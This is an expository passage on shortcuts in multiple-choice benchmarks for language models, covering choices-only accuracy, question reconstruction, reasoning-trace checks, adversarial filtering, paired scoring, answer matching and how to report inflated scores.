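Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test on 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. They drew 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. Each model answered with and without the question, and either immediately or after reasoning step by step. They gave the models no worked examples and told them to use any strategy necessary.

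All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer choices. GPT-5 had the highest ARC score, 55.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The table shows choices-only accuracy for six of the other models.

| Model | ARC, immediate answer | ARC, after reasoning | MMLU, immediate answer | MMLU, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
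| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs. With the question present, it helped in 25 or 27 (the paper gives both figures). Most of the choices-only success therefore does not depend on written reasoning. Command R, a much weaker model than GPT-5 Mini, scored within about a point of GPT-5 Mini on ARC when both answered immediately.

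Longer reasoning only slightly raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy. Balepur and colleagues suggest that models solve these items similarly however long they reason. But longer reasoning also improved accuracy little when the model saw the question, so this result is weak evidence about choices-only answering in particular.

When the researchers added an "I don't know" choice, GPT-5 Mini's ARC score after reasoning fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, and some models' scores hardly changed.

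The most worrying results came from SuperGPQA. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well from the choices alone as they did with the question, so their ordinary scores could have come largely from the choices. Reasoning helped these models more when they could see the question.

### The case that the tests are flawed

On one view, a test that a model can pass without reading the questions does not measure what its makers intended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that showing the choices changes the task, because a model then only has to tell a right answer from wrong ones instead of producing it. They recommend free-form answers instead of multiple choice.

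A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned on the answer choices alone and tested on items it had not seen, to measure how easily right and wrong answers can be told apart. Where a benchmark had no training set, the model was trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance | Fine-tuned on choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
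| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to improve on older ones. MMLU-Pro raised the number of choices from four to ten by adding distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The choices-only score rose by two points, even though the extra choices should have made guessing much harder. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Models prompted with only its choices, without fine-tuning, scored lower than on the original, but the fine-tuned model scored higher, so the cleaning had left or even concentrated clues that a model can learn from examples.

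The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of right and wrong answers determines how well a model could tell them apart without seeing the question. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If a model sees one answer at a time, and right and wrong answers are equally likely, its best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. An accuracy of 70% would thus mean that TV is at least 0.4. Any one model gives only a lower bound, because a better model might find more differences.

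But this distance does not distinguish artefacts from knowledge. A model can use knowledge from its training text to choose "rabbits eat grass" over "rabbits eat mice", even if the choices contain no artefacts. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning gives better evidence of artefacts. Given only the choices in MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. Seeing the choices of other questions teaches a model little about chemistry or law, so most of the 18-point gain probably came from learning what right answers in MMLU-Pro tend to look like. Some of it may have come from getting used to the unfamiliar task.

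TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is an even clearer case. Raman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Turner and Kurzeja, in which a decision tree scored almost 80% without reading the questions. A decision tree applies a short series of simple rules and has no knowledge of the world, so it can only have used patterns in the answer choices.

Pretraining on broad text may also give a model a cue to the right answer, without any training on the benchmark. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether right answers are more common topics than wrong ones. For each item, they searched Wikipedia for passages related to all the choices together, then assigned each passage to the choice it most resembled. Always picking the choice with the most passages scored up to 9.0 percentage points above guessing.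 The items came from two university courses and from SciQ, a set of crowdsourced science questions. The cue would therefore be available to language models on both exam and crowdsourced questions, though this test doesn't show whether they use it.

### The case that choices-only answers take skill

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) contains 2,801 commonsense questions, each asking which of four endings continues a sentence. Most came from computer science students, who earned extra credit for questions that fooled BERT, both before and after it had trained on other students' questions. With the opening sentence hidden, a fine-tuned BERT still scored 52.2% and OpenAI's GPT-1 scored 53.4%. BERT scored 67.5% with the full question, so it kept nearly two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing (25%) when the opening sentence was hidden.

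Chen and colleagues accept that artefacts such as length could be responsible. They also point out that some endings are absurd whatever comes before them, such as a man using his phone to tell his mother he doesn't have the phone, or a football player celebrating a field goal by turning into a fish. They argue that ruling out such endings is part of commonsense reasoning.

Ruling out implausible answers takes some knowledge of the world, which is a fair defence of a test of common sense in general but a weaker one for a test built around particular facts. One OpenBookQA question asks what magma contains, and a model can rule out leaves, soda and Silly Putty without knowing that magma contains iron. Its score then includes credit for a fact it may not know.

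Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for such skills in what the newer models wrote before answering. They studied 180 of these reasoning traces from ARC, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, and found five strategies:

- recalling facts, such as that all living things need energy
- discarding false choices, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice
- noticing what choices have in common, such as three being non-renewable resources
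- guessing the missing question and answering it
- using a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

They regard only the last strategy as a serious problem. On ARC, it also roughly halved the odds of a right answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

Models often guessed the missing question accurately. Among the ARC traces in which a model tried this, the guess matched the original in 83% of those that reached the correct answer and 9% of those that didn't. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. Some gap is inevitable, since a model that guesses the question correctly will usually answer it correctly. The figures exclude traces that used other strategies, so 83% isn't the share of all correct answers that came from reconstructing the question. On OpenBookQA, where *BenchMarker* gives a figure for every item, that share was about 30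 points out of 51.

In one trace, the answer choices are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identifies trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal, which leaves two odd ones out. It picks trees because schools more often ask about renewable resources. Finding the odd ones out uses knowledge that the question was meant to test, but choosing between them depends on knowing what teachers like to ask, which would raise a student's exam scores without the student knowing any more science.

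### Reconstruction or memory?

A model that had seen a question in training could also appear to reconstruct it by remembering it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they cannot rule this out, though they note that no guessed question exactly matched the original. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but not against a looser memory of the question. ARC had been public for seven years when they ran their test. The rise from 42% of LLaMA-2's successful guesses to 83% for the newer models may reflect better reasoning, more exposure to the questions, or differences between the two studies' methods.

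In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues do not count a correct answer from the choices alone as a shortcut if the models also guess the question correctly. On TruthfulQA, the three-model vote was right on 83% of items from the choices alone, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut. They conclude that choices-only accuracy greatly overstates the problem. But they also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions on web pages, and a model that remembered a question would pass their check just as one that inferred it from the choices would.

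Their check also does not rule out crude clues in the choices, because a strong model may reconstruct the question to solve an item that contains such a clue. The 6% describes only how three strong models reached their answers, so it is consistent with a decision tree scoring nearly 80% on TruthfulQA from clues in the choices.

The shortcut counts are also approximate. The GPT-5 judge that compared guessed questions with the originals matched human labels 82% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time, so a better judge might not help much.

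Testing models on questions they have not seen would better separate memory from reconstruction. Zotos and colleagues used two private sets of university questions, which current models are unlikely to have seen. If models could still reconstruct those questions from the answer choices, memory would be a poor explanation.

### Do the traces show how a model chose?

The list of strategies is useful only if the traces reflect how the models reached their answers. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks:

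1. They compared answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
2. They gave the traces to GPT-5, which could tell which choice the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
3. They altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly. For instance, they repeated the right answer, or replaced a choice with "banana". Every time, the model either mentioned the change or switched its answer.

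The first two checks would give the same results if a model chose an answer immediately and then wrote a justification for it. If a model gives the same answer without any reasoning, the reasoning may not have produced it. The third check is stronger, but the changes were obvious. A model that mentions a banana among three scientific purposes might not mention that one answer is more familiar to it than the others.

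The researchers treat the traces as tentative evidence, which seems right. GPT-5 could not determine from a trace whether the answer was correct, so successful and unsuccessful reasoning evidently look much alike. A more convincing test would be to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The 2024 random-question experiment came close to this, and it suggests that guessed questions can influence a model's answer, at least when the model is prompted to answer them.

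### Changing one answer choice

One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". The question still tests the same idea, since burning gas also gives off heat, but the right answer is now something found in a kitchen. The model then incorrectly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. Because the edit removed the clue but kept the knowledge being tested, this error is better evidence than the trace alone that the model had relied on the clue.

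The experiment tested only one item on one model. The new version also has its own odd one out, the glass bottle, which draws a guesser towards a wrong answer, so a fairer rewrite would have no obvious outlier. The experiment does not show that Gemini would have ignored the chemistry if it had seen the question.

The example helps separate bad clues from good ones. Trees and the car engine both stand out from the other choices. Trees stand out because they are renewable, the property the model inferred the question was about, but the car engine stands out for a reason unrelated to heat. Picking the odd one out can therefore be a shortcut on one item and a use of relevant knowledge on another, and a choices-only score counts both as successes.

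Chandak's group and Balepur's group address partly different questions. Chandak's group fine-tuned models on the answer choices, which shows what clues the data contains and matters most for models that have trained on the benchmark. Balepur's group used prompting, which tests what a model can do without that training, and some of that ability is real knowledge. The evidence that artefacts exist is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much of a prompted model's success comes from skill.

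### Do models use these clues when they can see the question?

Chandak and colleagues accept that a model able to use a shortcut does not necessarily use it when it sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger tested this in 2024 with a contrast set, which consists of pairs of questions that have the same choices but different right answers. For example, both questions might offer "rain" and "the sun", with "rain" right for one and "the sun" right for the other. A model that ignores the question can get only one of the two right.

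They found 820 such questions in a pool of 7,611 from ARC, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, QASC, PIQA and Social IQa. They ranked 12 open models by accuracy on the full pool and on the contrast set. The two rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, where 1 means identical order. They concluded that none of the models owed its rank mainly to shortcuts.

The result suggests that the rankings are reliable, but it doesn't show that the scores are, because shortcuts that helped every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The contrast set also underrepresents the benchmarks where shortcuts matter most. OpenBookQA supplies 22 of its 820 questions and PIQA supplies 4, while CommonsenseQA and QASC together supply 662. The method can use an answer only if it is right for one question and wrong for another, which tends to exclude answers whose wording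 gives them away, such as OpenBookQA's sensible choices among silly ones.

### What carries over to tests built from knowledge bases

GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC shows that a model can do well without seeing the question even when professionals wrote the test. ARC's questions come from school exams, so this score is not evidence about building tests from a knowledge base. The more relevant results come from *BenchMarker*, which ran its three-model vote on OpenBookQA, QASC, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

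Reconstructing the question from the answer choices probably explains much of the gap between the vote's 51% on OpenBookQA and its 13% on QASC. OpenBookQA's four choices often suggest a single topic, as ARC's do, but QASC's seldom do because its distractors are borrowed from other questions. This makes QASC harder for a model that can't see the question, although the same distractors help a model that can.

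On Social IQa, 23% of items counted as having a shortcut. This is no evidence of a shortcut, because if three models guessed independently and at random among the three choices, their majority vote would be right on 26% of items, and they would almost never guess the question. Reconstruction should also be harder here than on ARC, because the missing text includes an invented story about particular people. A reader can infer from "mop up" that something spilled, but not whether the question is about what happened before or after. The ten models that answered the whole items averaged about 80% on both the flagged items and the rest.

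CommonsenseQA's questions come in sets of three that share a topic, which limits how much reconstructing the question can help, because guessing the topic does not reveal which target is right. The ten models averaged 70% on the items flagged for shortcuts and 78% on the others. If the flagged items were easier, the models would be expected to score higher on them.

Among the program-generated benchmarks, WordNetQA's "is a type of" questions are the most vulnerable to choices-only prompting, because a current model could probably pick the most general term without the training that RoBERTa needed. Choices-only prompting would reveal little about CycIC, whose known shortcuts depend on the question stem, or about RICA, where a model can't infer the question from choices such as "more" and "less".

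## Estimating how much shortcuts inflate a score, and reducing them

Choices-only accuracy measures how often a model can do without the question. It doesn't say how much lower the ordinary score would be without that help. A simple formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the items and otherwise picks from the choices with success rate c. Its accuracy is then

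A = s + (1 − s)c

which rearranges to

s = (A − c) / (1 − c)

If c is the chance level, this is the usual correction for guessing. Using choices-only accuracy for c corrects for a better guesser.

On WordNetQA's "is a type of" questions, RoBERTa scored 87.7% when given both the question and the choices, while a version trained on the choices alone scored 57.3%. The formula gives 0.304 / 0.427, so the model could answer about 71% of the questions without shortcuts. Correcting only for the 20% chance rate gives 85%.

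### Where the formula goes wrong

The two scores come from separately trained models. One RoBERTa was trained on WordNetQA without the stems, so it could learn only from clues in the choices. The other was trained with the stems and may have learned fewer of those clues. If so, 57.3% is too high a value for c, and 71% is too low an estimate of s.

This matters a lot for RoBERTa's score before any training on WordNetQA, which was 71.0%. The model had not yet seen these items and so had no opportunity to learn their clues, which makes chance a better value for c than 57.3%. With c at chance, the formula gives an estimate that the model knew 64% of the answers. With c at 57.3%, the estimate is only 32%, which would mean that training on at most 3,000 items more than doubled the model's knowledge. If the trained model did use the clues fully, its knowledge rose by only about 7 points, from 64%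 to 71%, while its accuracy rose by 17 points.

The formula also requires the success rate of guessing on items the model doesn't know, but 57.3% is an average over all items. Everyday concepts like trousers may be easy both to know and to guess. If guesses were right only 40% of the time on unfamiliar concepts, s would be about 80%.

Finally, c may reflect knowledge that the formula counts as guessing. Picking "garment" as the most general of five terms takes some understanding of categories, and current models often work out the missing question from the choices.

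### Bounds, and counting instead of estimating

Even without these assumptions, the share of items that the full model got right and the choices-only model got wrong must be between 30.4% and 42.7%. It is smallest if the full model also got right everything the choices-only model did, which leaves 87.7 − 57.3 = 30.4%. It can't exceed 42.7% because the choices-only model got only 100 − 57.3 = 42.7% of the items wrong.

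Dividing both bounds by 42.7% gives a range of 71% to 100% for the full model's accuracy on the items that the choices-only model missed. The formula's answer is the lower end of that range.

Anyone who has both sets of answers can count the items directly. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for HellaSwag, in which a model picks one of four endings for a short text. Each model was run with and without the text. Qwen 2.5 32B got 67% of the items right both times, 25% only with the text, 3% only without it, and 5% wrong both times. Its ordinary accuracy was therefore 92% and its choices-only accuracy 70%. The formula gives 73%, but the model's actual accuracy on the items it had missed without the text was 83% (25 / 30).

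Another model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 86% with the text and 50% without it. On the items it had missed without the text, it scored 82%, almost the same as Qwen. The six-point gap between the two models on the full benchmark may therefore come largely from how well each one can judge the endings without the text.

The *BenchMarker* results allow the same check on four of the benchmarks built from knowledge bases. Three strong models voted on the answer to each item after seeing only the choices. The table compares the formula's estimate with the average accuracy of ten models on the items that the vote got wrong.

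| Benchmark | Ten models, all items | Three-model vote, choices only | Formula | Ten models, items the vote missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 87% | 51% | 73% | 84% |
| Social IQa | 80% | 52% | 58% | 73% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78% | 14% | 74% | 77% |
| QASC | 60% | 13% | 54% | 58% |
| HellaSwag | 78% | 84% | below zero | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too low in every case, especially where choices-only accuracy is high. It fails completely on HellaSwag because three strong models scored higher without the text than the ten models, some of them weak, scored with it.

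The last column isn't a perfect measure of knowledge either, because models can still make lucky guesses on the items the vote missed, and those items may be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. But the drop from the first column to the last is a reasonable estimate of the inflation for models that have only been prompted. The drop is between one and seven points on the four knowledge-base benchmarks and 15 on HellaSwag. Models fine-tuned on a benchmark could gain more from shortcuts.

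### Choosing better distractors

Reducing the inflation usually starts with the distractors. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of getting them from a knowledge base. The researchers wanted distractors that were informative (related enough to the question to be tempting) and fair (clearly wrong).

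A program generated three-choice questions from ATOMIC, and separately from a combination of ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, a large public store of facts. In a question about what losing weight is for, the right answer is "being healthier" and the distractors are "embedded software" and "buying things in store". The program took each distractor from an entry with the same relation as the right answer but a different starting concept, and rejected any distractor that the knowledge base listed as a right answer.

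Within those rules, the researchers tried four ways of choosing distractors. The first three were picking them at random, picking those most similar to the right answer, and picking those most similar to the question. In both similarity methods, they capped the similarity score to try to keep out paraphrases of the right answer. The fourth method used random distractors but kept only the questions that were hard for simple classifiers.

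They then trained RoBERTa on each set of questions and tested it on existing benchmarks, without using those benchmarks' own training data.

| Distractors in the training questions | CommonsenseQA, after training on the combined sources | Social IQa, after training on ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| Random | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| Similar to the right answer | 68.5% | 61.6% |
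| Similar to the question | 60.9% | 51.6% |
| Random, hard questions only | 64.7% | 51.8% |

Random distractors did about as well as those chosen to resemble the right answer. Ma and colleagues suspect that distractors similar to the question led the model to learn a new shortcut, picking the choice least like the question. This shortcut works on the generated questions but not on other benchmarks.

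Keeping only the hard questions caused a different problem, as the researchers found when they read the remaining questions and saw that many had distractors that were also correct. A knowledge base never lists every true fact, so the program can't detect every true distractor, and a question with two right answers looks hard to a classifier. For example, all three choices are acceptable in a generated question that begins "A person can". On samples of 50 questions from each source, people scored only 78.0% and 80.7%.

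These results are indirect evidence about tests, because the researchers measured how well the questions trained a model. They didn't report choices-only accuracy for the four methods, which would show directly which method leaves the fewest clues. The researchers suggest mixing random and adversarial distractors. That could work, but a mixture can leave its own clues, as in the QASC question where three choices end in "in groundwater" and the rest come from unrelated topics.

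Language models, too, sometimes write distractors that are correct. Balepur and colleagues compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has additional distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. Their automated judges flagged more than one correct answer in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items. In one question about how an atomic number changes after certain particles are emitted, the official answer is "zero" and one of the added distractors is "does not change". The share of items flagged for implausible distractors also rose, from 7% to 17%.

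Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that fall must come from correct answers that the key marks as wrong. A benchmark can therefore become harder without becoming a better test. Three people checked each candidate for QASC's development and test questions, which was a more reliable safeguard.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering uses a model to weed out whatever it finds too easy. HellaSwag's makers used it to choose distractors. The makers of WinoGrande, a large set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, used it to remove whole items, with an algorithm called AFLite. It works like this:

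1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists, and have each one predict the answers to the items it didn't train on.
4. Remove the items that the classifiers get right most often.
5. Repeat until few easy items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

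In the study by Ma and colleagues, AFLite removed more than 80% of the training questions, keeping about 101,000 of 535,000 from ATOMIC and 29,000 of 157,000 from the combined sources.

The method's main attraction is that you can use it without knowing what the artefacts are. But for the same reason, it can't distinguish an item that is easy because a word gives away the answer from one that is easy because the model has learned the fact.

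Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of filtering or rebalancing can remove every cue. They illustrate this with a training set of four phrases, labelled by whether the sentiment is positive:

- "very good": positive
- "very bad": negative
- "not good": negative
- "not bad": positive

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong and have to guess on "good" alone.

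Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label. The pairs would then give no clue to the label, but the training set would also contain nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove every misleading cue without removing everything there is to learn.

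They also question whether removing all such patterns is desirable. Much of common sense consists of default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model that has learned this will sometimes be wrong, for example when the gift is disappointing. But a filter that removes every item a default can answer would remove much of what a commonsense benchmark is supposed to test.

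Their last argument is that filtered datasets started out hard, but larger models soon solved them. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 59% to 86% on its predecessor SWAG, typically within a year or two. These numbers don't show how much of the improvement came from shortcuts, since the larger models also knew more.

The argument about lost signal is strongest for training data. A test set doesn't need to teach a model anything, so its makers can balance it much more aggressively. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend moving from large-scale fine-tuning to tests with few or no training examples. They also accept that balancing can help remove some cues.

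Results from filtered benchmarks are mixed. HellaSwag filtered its distractors against the models of 2019, yet a small model fine-tuned on the choices alone scored 87% in 2025. WinoGrande has held up much better. When Chizhov and colleagues hid the sentence from Gemma 3 12B, the model scored 49.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing. But WinoGrande's choices are single words, which leave little room for clues, so AFLite may not be the reason.

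### Scoring questions in pairs

A test-maker can also write questions in pairs, so that a clue that helps on one question hurts on the other. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun questions written by experts, uses such pairs. One pair consists of the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". The reader has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and changing that one word changes the answer.

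Researchers usually scored the twins in each pair separately. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead gave a point only when a model got both right. A group of related items gets the score of its lowest-scoring item. The table shows results for a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande.

| Test | Scored singly | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
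| Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WinoGrande, paired items only | 71.5% | 58.5% |

Random guessing, without any shortcuts, can explain much of the drops of 10 and 13 points. Suppose a model reliably gets both answers right in some pairs and guesses in the rest. A single score of 71.5% then implies that it reliably answers 43% of the pairs and, with lucky guesses included, should get both twins right in about 57%. The actual figure on WinoGrande was 58.5%, so the drop there was no larger than guessing would produce, and paired scoring found no sign of shortcuts. On the Winograd schemas, the same calculation predicts 85%. The model scored about five points less, a difference of only seven of the 136 pairs.

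Paired scores are most informative when they fall below chance. Elazar and colleagues also tested models without any training on the task, by asking which of the two special words, such as "large" or "small", belongs in each sentence. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large got 54.9% of single sentences right but only 12.5% of pairs. This means it got exactly one sentence right in about 85% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model does this if it prefers the same word in both sentences. The pattern is not random, although Elazar and colleagues describe the models' performance that way. It suggests that the model mostly ignored the difference between the two sentences that determines which word is correct.

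Hiding part of the sentence gave better evidence of artefacts. With the trophy and the suitcase deleted, the example reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could answer. A trained model still got both twins right in 40% of the Winograd pairs and 31% of the WinoGrande pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the Winograd result may come from memorisation, since the trophy sentence appears on many web pages.

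Paired scoring doesn't remove artefacts, and Elazar and colleagues point out that it fails when both twins contain a clue. It also needs questions that come in suitable groups. CommonsenseQA has these because each worker wrote three questions with the same three targets. Scoring each set as a unit would give no credit to a model that always picks "waterfall". RICA's 24 versions of each rule would also suit this method. WordNetQA's cluster-level accuracy helps less, because a rule such as picking the most general term can work on every question in a cluster.

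### Checking the items

Many faults are obvious on reading the questions, but few people read thousands of them. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. HellaSwag's right endings come from video captions and how-to articles, while OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 68.6% of the questions. It also found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions, including advice to choose car seats of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

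On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the text that the ending was supposed to continue. Many of these unchanged answers were wrong, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the text when it had it. A model that scores 92% with the text and 70% without it must give the same right answer on at least 62% of the questions, whatever its method. Counting the questions it gets right only with the text, and those it gets right only without it, is more informative than counting unchanged answers.

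They also found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. This is partly because the scoring method picks the ending with the highest average probability per word or word fragment. Later words in a text are easier to predict, so longer endings tend to have higher averages. This doesn't necessarily inflate the total score, because a preference for length would gain points on some questions and lose them on others. In a separate count, the right ending was the longest in only 23% of the questions.

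From these findings, Chizhov and colleagues drew up five requirements for a valid commonsense benchmark:

- **Language:** All the text is grammatical, including the distractors. Anyone who wants to test how models handle typos should make a separate version.
- **Sense:** Every choice is reasonable and coherent by itself, and a distractor is wrong only in relation to the question. The question must also matter to the answer.
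- **A distinct answer:** The right choice fits clearly better than the others.
- **Length:** The choices don't vary much in length, and the right one is equally likely to be the longest, the shortest or in between.
- **Content:** The questions contain nothing toxic or unethical and, for small models, avoid specialist knowledge.

OpenBookQA's question about magma breaks the rule about sense, because Silly Putty makes little sense as an answer to almost any science question. But the list mainly targets faults in the wording and the choices. CycIC's question about who did something affecting Melody could meet all five requirements, even though a model can rule out three of the five names just because they aren't in the story.

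Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as software called BenCheck. It can hide the question or replace it with meaningless Latin filler, count how often the right answer is the longest or shortest, and replace the right answer with "none of the above". Using Gemma 3 12B, they found that PIQA, which asks for the better of two practical solutions, has the same weakness as HellaSwag. The model scored 86.4% with the goal and 77.1% without it. On the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected version, it scored 84.6% with the goal and 79.7% without it. That version has only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that better grammar removed the clues.

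*BenchMarker* checks for different problems, using web search, guessed questions and 19 writing rules. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it costs about two cents per question, or about $20 for a thousand-question benchmark. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it costs 10 to 15 cents per question.

The judges are good enough to compare benchmarks but not to decide which individual items to delete. On the writing rules, the best single judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never found a fault would have agreed 74% of the time. The web search was right 71% of the time, and most of its errors were missed copies.

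Removing the items flagged for shortcuts or web copies didn't change the order of the ten models. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first. Balepur and colleagues therefore consider writing errors the most urgent problem. Their evidence supports this for comparing prompted models, but a model fine-tuned on a benchmark has more opportunity to benefit from its shortcuts.

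Repairing flagged items is harder than finding them. Balepur and colleagues gave three language models the faulty TruthfulQA questions and a list of each question's errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, has a similar problem: the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, while grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. Anyone revising a benchmark therefore needs to rerun all the checks, not only the one for the fault being fixed.

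### Removing the choices altogether

A model can't use clues in the answer choices if it isn't shown the choices. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model only has to compare two answers, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is true without a reference.

Chandak and colleagues tested how well different methods agree with reliable grading. They used Scott's π, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

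π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It has the same form as the correction for guessing.

They started with hard competition problems from a dataset called MATH, because a program can check those answers exactly. They graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers in several ways:

| Grading method | Agreement with exact checking (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
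| Answer matching by the small Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each choice separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the exact check, the model picked the right choice but couldn't produce the answer on its own.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers graded about 800 responses on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best answer-matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, so their agreement with the models shows that models can do this comparison but doesn't show that the references are correct. Agreement was low for multiple choice partly because recognising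 an answer is easier than producing one, even on a test with no artefacts.

The main drawback is that questions have to be dropped. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their choices, and others have several right answers. Removing both kinds left the researchers with fewer than half the questions. The remaining set leaned towards science and mathematics, with far fewer questions on law, psychology and history.

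Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they were given choices. But Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could raise its score under answer matching by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

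This method would suit some tests built from knowledge bases much better than others. CycIC's question about Melody usually has one right name, and removing the choices would also remove the useless distractors. WordNetQA's question about trousers has several right answers, but a program could take them all from WordNet, including "garment" and "clothing", and accept any of them. CommonsenseQA would be the hardest to convert, because a bridge is only one of many places to stand and watch a river while staying dry, and ConceptNet doesn't list the others.

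### What to print beside the accuracy

Most of the figures a reader needs are easy to calculate once someone has run a model with and without the question stems. The most useful addition is the model's full-question accuracy on the items it missed when given only the choices, because this requires no assumptions about how the model guesses. Researchers should also report whether the model was trained on the benchmark.

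The table is an example of such a report for Qwen 2.5 32B on HellaSwag. The results come from Chizhov and colleagues unless the table cites another source.

| Figure | Value for HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with the margin of error for 10,042 items | 92%, plus or minus 0.5 points |
| Chance level | 25% |
| Human accuracy | About 95% |
| Choices-only accuracy of the same model, prompted | 70% |
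| Choices-only accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the choices | 87% (Qwen3-4B, from Chandak and colleagues) |
| Items right only with the stem | 25% |
| Items right only without the stem | 3% |
| Accuracy on the items missed from the choices alone | 83% |
| Accuracy when all the questions in a group must be right | Not available, because the items aren't in groups |
| Items with more than one acceptable answer | 8% (judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
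| Items where the right answer is the longest, and the shortest | 23% and 23% |
| Items found on web pages | 0% in a sample of 1,000 (from Balepur and colleagues, whose search misses many copies) |
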